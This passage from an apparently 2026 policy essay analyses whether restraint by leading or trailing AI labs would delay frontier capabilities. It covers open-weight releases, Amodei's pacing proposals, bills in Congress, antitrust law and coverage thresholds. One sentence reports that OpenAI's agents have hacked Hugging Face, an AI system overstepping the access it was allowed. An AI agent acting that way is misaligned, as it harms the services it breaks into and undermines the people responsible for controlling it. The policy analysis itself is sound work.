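The leading model changed six times, but the leading lab only twice. OpenAI was first for all but 23 days of this period. But some of its leads were too small to mean much. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 0.3 points lower, and Claude Fable 5 came equally close to GPT-5.5 Pro in June. With a slightly different set of tests, the leading lab could have changed more often.

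The index also cannot show which lab will reach the next capability first, because it leaves out unreleased models. A lab that ranks third on its released models could be finishing a training run that will move it into the lead.

Google was in a similar position in autumn 2025. On 17 November its Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than four points behind GPT-5 Pro, and the next day Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro. If Google had held back training that model, outsiders would have seen restraint by a trailing lab, but the frontier would have moved later. OpenAI passed Gemini 3 Pro's score 23 days after its release. Judging only by release dates, the delay would therefore have been roughly three weeks if OpenAI's progress didn't depend on Google's, and longer if OpenAI had learned from Gemini 3 Pro or hurried to answer it.

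Meta also caught up quickly. On 12 October 2026 it released two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, reports that Muse Wonder Full was two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index. Its results depended heavily on the task. Meta reported that the model passed 13.1 percent of a set of legal tasks, compared with 8.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, but scored 59 percent at rebuilding computer programs from scratch, below Opus 5.5's 70.5 percent. Meta cautioned that it might not have set up its rivals' models as well as possible.

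Forlini reports that the testing company Vals ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks. If that ranking is right, Meta had the best public model for cybersecurity, and holding back its next advance there would be restraint by a leader. On general ability, Meta's position weakened again within weeks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon ranked only third on the Artificial Analysis index in November, yet it scored five points more than Muse Wonder Full.

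Lack of money is also unlikely to keep Meta far behind. The company planned $145 billion of capital spending on computing in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. A trailing lab with those resources could take the lead by the end of a single training run, so its decision to start or postpone that run could matter more than its current rank suggests.

The leader, for predicting when the next capability arrives, is the lab that would reach it first, whatever its ranking. Under this definition, frequent changes of lead don't contradict the claim that the leader's restraint matters more.

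### When a capability becomes widely available

Some harms depend less on when the first lab reaches a capability than on when many people can use it. A model that can break into computer systems poses a different danger when only a few employees have it than when any criminal can run it. The leading lab often controls when a capability first exists, but a trailing lab that publishes its model's weights may control when it becomes widely available.

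Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October 2026, three days after Muse Wonder. ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports that it has 816 billion parameters and that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called it the most capable American open-weight model. Meta said it had built in strong safeguards, but anyone who downloads the weights can modify the model, and Meta can't take back the copies.

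Edwards and Emberson (2026) report in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an average of four months. A leading lab may also sell its model only with filters against dangerous uses. A trailing lab is therefore usually the first to make a capability available without such limits.

In the example of Labs A and B, A reaches a capability at month 12 and B at month 17. Suppose A keeps its weights private while B publishes its own as soon as it can. If B delays publication by nine months, the arrival date stays at month 12, but unrestricted access moves from month 17 to month 26. If A instead delays its training by nine months, B publishes seven months later, at month 24, on the learning view and still at month 17 on the replacement view. B's restraint therefore delays unrestricted access more than A's does on either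 view.

However, another open-weight lab can release a similar model if B does not. In April 2026 two Chinese labs, Moonshot and DeepSeek, released Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four days apart. Epoch AI gives them scores of 151.4 and 149.7, a difference within the margin of error. If Moonshot had kept its weights private, the public would still have had a nearly equal model within the week. Meta claimed only that Muse Spark Open rivals the leading Chinese open-weight models and sometimes beats them, so withholding it would probably have barely delayed public access to a model of similar ability. The delay would be longer if the lab showing restraint were months ahead of other open-weight labs.

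### When the leader has already stopped

A trailing lab's restraint can directly affect when a capability arrives once the leader has held back for long enough. If every lab except Meta stopped, the delay would last until Meta reached the capability by itself. Forlini calls a slowdown without Meta a case of "the weakest link" and concludes that it could effectively mean no slowdown. That conclusion is too strong, because the delay would be close to zero only if Meta had already been about to reach the capability.

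In the learning version of the example, if A halts permanently, the arrival date moves from month 12 to month 24, when B arrives independently. If B also delays by nine months, the date moves to month 33. With a third lab that would arrive independently at month 19, B's delay does not change the date unless that lab also holds back.

The claim that the leader's restraint matters more is therefore weakest when a follower's restraint allows the leader to pause or extends a pause the leader has already begun. The RSP and some of the race models make such effects plausible, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have paused in 2026 because a follower slowed down. Frequent changes in which lab leads mainly make it harder to tell whose restraint counts as the leader's. A trailing lab can also delay public misuse by withholding open weights, even if this doesn't change when the capability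 first arrives.

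## Which labs current slowdown proposals would bind

In 2023 Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes on AI policy, sorted possible slowdowns by which labs would take part and how close AI was to a "critical system". He used the term for a system that would cause an existential catastrophe if deployed with the wrong goals, or that could avert one if its goals were right.

| Who slows down | When | Verdict | Main reason |
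|---|---|---|---|
| One careful leading lab | early | bad | it loses its influence and gains little time |
| All leading labs | early | bad | they use up their lead over other labs |
| All leading labs | near critical systems | great | they gain time when it is most useful |
| American labs, under a moratorium | early | bad | progress speeds up afterwards, with more labs in front |
| American labs, under strong regulation | no set time | good | foreign labs may eventually take over |
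| Labs everywhere, under a treaty | no set time | great | the main danger is that the treaty collapses |

Stein-Perlman argued that if a careful leader slows down early, it leaves less careful labs to build the critical systems. The leader also gives up the chance to stay in front and slow down later, when a delay would be worth more. He opposed an early slowdown by all the leading labs for a similar reason.

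In Gan's model, a leader regains its old lead after a temporary pause, which weakens this argument somewhat. Stein-Perlman also assumed that the leading labs, which he listed as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and perhaps Anthropic, were unusually careful. That is harder to assume of OpenAI now that its agents have hacked Hugging Face.

His objection to acting early may no longer apply either. He expected people to recognise that critical systems were coming about a year before they arrived. The think tank IFP notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic now expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. If they are right, a joint slowdown that would have been premature in 2023 could soon be well timed.

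### Whether a dramatic act could move others

One critic replied that Stein-Perlman had left out politics. If a leading lab shut down because it considered its work too dangerous, governments and rival researchers might take the danger much more seriously. The critic compared this to the effect of public warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. A lab that gives up its business is also more convincing than one that warns of catastrophe while building the technology. The critic claimed only that the political effects of a shutdown might outweigh the direct delay, not that a shutdown would work.

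No leading lab has tried anything as drastic as a shutdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI soon promised the same. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. These reactions are weak evidence about what a shutdown would achieve, because promising to admit evaluators is a much smaller step.

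Stein-Perlman's claim that a lab becomes irrelevant when it falls behind is probably too strong. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices. In a footnote he adds that a company that isn't in the lead can still set an example, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz counts this against Anthropic's strategy, since the company could set an example from second place without pushing the frontier as hard.

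### Amodei's joint slowdown and proposed law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

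Amodei believed that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used the time to make their models behave as intended. Like Stein-Perlman, he thought slowing down in 2023 would have been too early, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set voluntary standards while lawmakers worked on legislation.

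Altman agreed that labs needed to pace frontier development. But three days after the essay, he criticised companies that imply they will slow down only if their rivals do, according to *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026). The criticism also applies to the lead condition in Anthropic's safety policy.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation for companies at or near the frontier. He argued that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. The legislation would require companies to assess the risks of training and internal use as well as release, submit to testing, admit embedded evaluators, and wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successors. It would also let the government block a model whose capabilities had passed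 certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The wait would last 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a trial of the idea. The proposed rule applies to a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities", so who has to wait depends on which model lawmakers compare it with. Every firm near the frontier would have to wait if the comparison is with the same company's previous model, but if it is with the best model anywhere, a follower that had only matched the leader could use its new model at once.

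If each new model doubles the speed of research, a 60-day wait sets the leader back 30 days per model, by the same arithmetic as for the 14-day wait. A follower that never had to wait but otherwise advanced at the same speed would erase a two-month lead after two models. It would then also have to wait whenever it advanced the frontier.

No American law could make a Chinese lab wait. Amodei wants to slow Chinese labs by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, ending their remote access to data centres and acting against distillation. In Gan's terms, the restrictions on computing power would reduce a follower's own research speed, and the measures against distillation would reduce diffusion. Amodei thinks the resulting lead would give American companies room to be careful. But he rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian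 states to build powerful AI first.

### Bills in Congress

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the think tank FAI, the act's strictest duties would fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years. These developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending would have to publish and follow a safety framework.

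According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the Commerce Secretary could also suspend a frontier developer's training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. This power could stop a leading or a trailing lab in an emergency, but it would not steadily slow either one.

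Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, was narrower. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether it could turn them into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him and objects that legislators can learn from a company's draft what the company is willing to settle for.

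Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such a ban would apply to any lab subject to the law, whether it leads or trails.

### How much time the American lead can buy

The AI Futures Project answered Amodei's second essay on 1 December. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supported most of Amodei's rules but wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would gain time and show China that the Americans were serious. The two countries would then negotiate an international slowdown, which the group calls Plan A. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing to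 China.

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already make American companies slow down, and that setting up the rules would take little time. The group considers China's cooperation important because it thinks making the risk very small will take many years, and the American lead is much shorter than that. Lifland reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough, though he admits Amodei doesn't say so. Amodei's September plan did include an agreement with China.

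In Gan's calibration, the leader can slow down enough to delay the final milestone by up to 29 months and still finish first. That would cover the year or two Amodei hopes for, if China is as weak a follower as the calibration assumes, but not a delay of many years. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how long safety research will take, which nobody can measure yet.

In Lifland's model, Amodei's rules would gain only part of the time he wants. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to an AI model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if labs kept to it throughout. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining gains only two or three days because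 other research continues, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. All of these figures are medians of wide ranges.

Lifland would rather limit the computing power that labs use for AI research than block models at capability thresholds. A uniform limit would first slow the labs with the most computing power, even if they were not in the lead.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

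The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option to slow down rather than a pause. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further, telling Axios that survival depended on labs coordinating to slow the race.

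Zhao's signature on the letter did not commit Meta, whose chief executive rejected a coordinated slowdown in October. The letter is better evidence that researchers at several labs would accept joint restraint than that their employers would.

IFP considers "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies. It proposes that the government identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A lab that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move staff and computing power into safety research or useful applications. The leading lab would probably cross first, and each trailing lab would face the same incentive when it crossed. IFP also wants any policy to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious labs.

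Labs that slow down together need to know that the others have slowed down too. IFP recommends a joint government and industry consortium to develop verification technology. Anthropic said in June that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another.

### What a second and third lab add

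Adding a third lab to the example of Labs A and B shows what a wider group can gain. Working alone, A would arrive at month 12, B at month 24 and Lab C at month 30. B arrives at month 17 and C at month 18 if they copy A. On the replacement view, B and C would arrive on those dates even without A.

| Who delays by 15 months | Arrival date, learning view | Arrival date, replacement view |
|---|---|---|
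| A | month 24 (12 later) | month 17 (5 later) |
| A and B | month 27 (15 later) | month 18 (6 later) |
| A, B and C | month 27 (15 later) | month 27 (15 later) |
| B alone or C alone | month 12 (no change) | month 12 (no change) |

On the learning view, A would reach the capability at month 27 after a 15-month delay, but B would reach it at month 24. If B also holds back, A gets there first. B's restraint therefore delays the capability by three months, but only if A is also holding back. C's restraint makes no difference unless A and B delay the capability beyond month 30.

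B would have to wait only three months, less than A, to move its independent date from month 24 to month 27. But B would give up its chance to overtake A, so it might want more in return than the short delay suggests.

On the replacement view, B's participation gains only one month, because C is right behind. The group gains the full 15 months only if C also joins. An agreement between the top two labs could therefore be nearly complete on one view and almost useless on the other.

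### Antitrust law

If A needs B's help, the simplest solution is an agreement between them, but American antitrust law might forbid it. Felstead explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the justification, and a joint pause looks much like such an agreement.

Safety may not be an adequate defence even if a court considers it. The Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Labs that lost such a case could owe triple damages. State attorneys general could also sue even if federal officials chose not to.

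Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023) that a developer pause when tests find a sufficiently dangerous capability in its frontier model. Other developers would learn of the result and pause work on similar models until everyone had adequate safeguards. Labs could do this voluntarily, by mutual agreement, through contracts with a shared auditor or under a legal requirement. The legal risk depends on which arrangement they use.

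Felstead sees little legal risk in voluntary pauses but a great deal in a mutual agreement. A shared auditor would be easier to defend, though one lab's failed test would still limit another's output. A law would remove most of the risk, because companies that obey it are not conspiring. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead suggests that they explain how they would treat a safety pause.

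Any scheme that notifies rivals of a capability also gives them proof that it is feasible. Alaga and Schuett's scheme would stop developers from publishing related research, which protects the method but doesn't hide that the capability exists. If a notified lab kept working, the scheme could speed up its progress.

Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle on the learning view because, in the example, A can gain 12 of the 15 months by deciding independently, without an agreement with other labs.

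### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that critics worry a slowdown would strengthen the largest labs just as others were trying to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and he questions whether the industry should police itself. Freedom Bunker quotes a similar objection from the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, who fears that established labs would write rules that keep others out.

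These critics are right about a freeze on every lab, since the followers could no longer catch up. But a rule that slows only the leaders narrows their lead. Compliance costs could still favour big companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over more revenue.

Much of the dispute is about which companies a law would cover. According to 陈, the framework Anthropic published in June would cover companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. 陈 counts five companies that qualify: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

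David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objects that leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the proposed cutoff. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he thinks smaller developers would bear a relatively heavier burden. In OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, he adds that the rules would presumably cover a start-up that merely adapts an open-weight model of that size. The June framework would not cover a small start-up, which would meet neither financial condition. His objection would be much stronger if the draft bill omitted those conditions.

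Sacks also conceded in October that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should spare smaller companies behind the frontier, so he and Sacks may agree more on the principle than on the cutoff. A fixed cutoff would also cover more companies every year. If training runs double in size every six months, as Gan assumes for labs' computing power, they grow a hundredfold in about 40 months. A cutoff that rose with the frontier would keep covering the leader and its closest rivals without gradually taking in everyone else.

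### Whom a slowdown must include

On the replacement view, a slowdown must include every lab that could reach the capability during the planned delay. If Amodei's estimates of the gaps are right, even a six-month delay would have to include most of the leading American companies, and a delay of more than a year would have to include the Chinese labs too. Voluntary restraint by one or two companies would achieve little, so supporters would need a broad law and then a treaty. The rules would also have to bind companies that are still catching up, which makes it harder to answer the charge that the rules protect incumbents.

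On the learning view, the leader can start slowing down alone, and other labs only need to join before they would reach the capability on their own. Google would have to join early because it has the computing power and research staff to advance without the others. A lab that depends heavily on distillation could join later, even if its released models score nearly as well. An American slowdown could then last longer than the visible American lead, as supporters of the "America First" argument hope.

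The two views differ most on whether Amodei's goal, a slowdown of a year or two, requires China's participation. American companies might achieve it without China if Chinese labs depend heavily on American research, but probably not if those labs would advance at nearly the same speed alone. Lifland's goal of many years would almost certainly require China's participation on either view.
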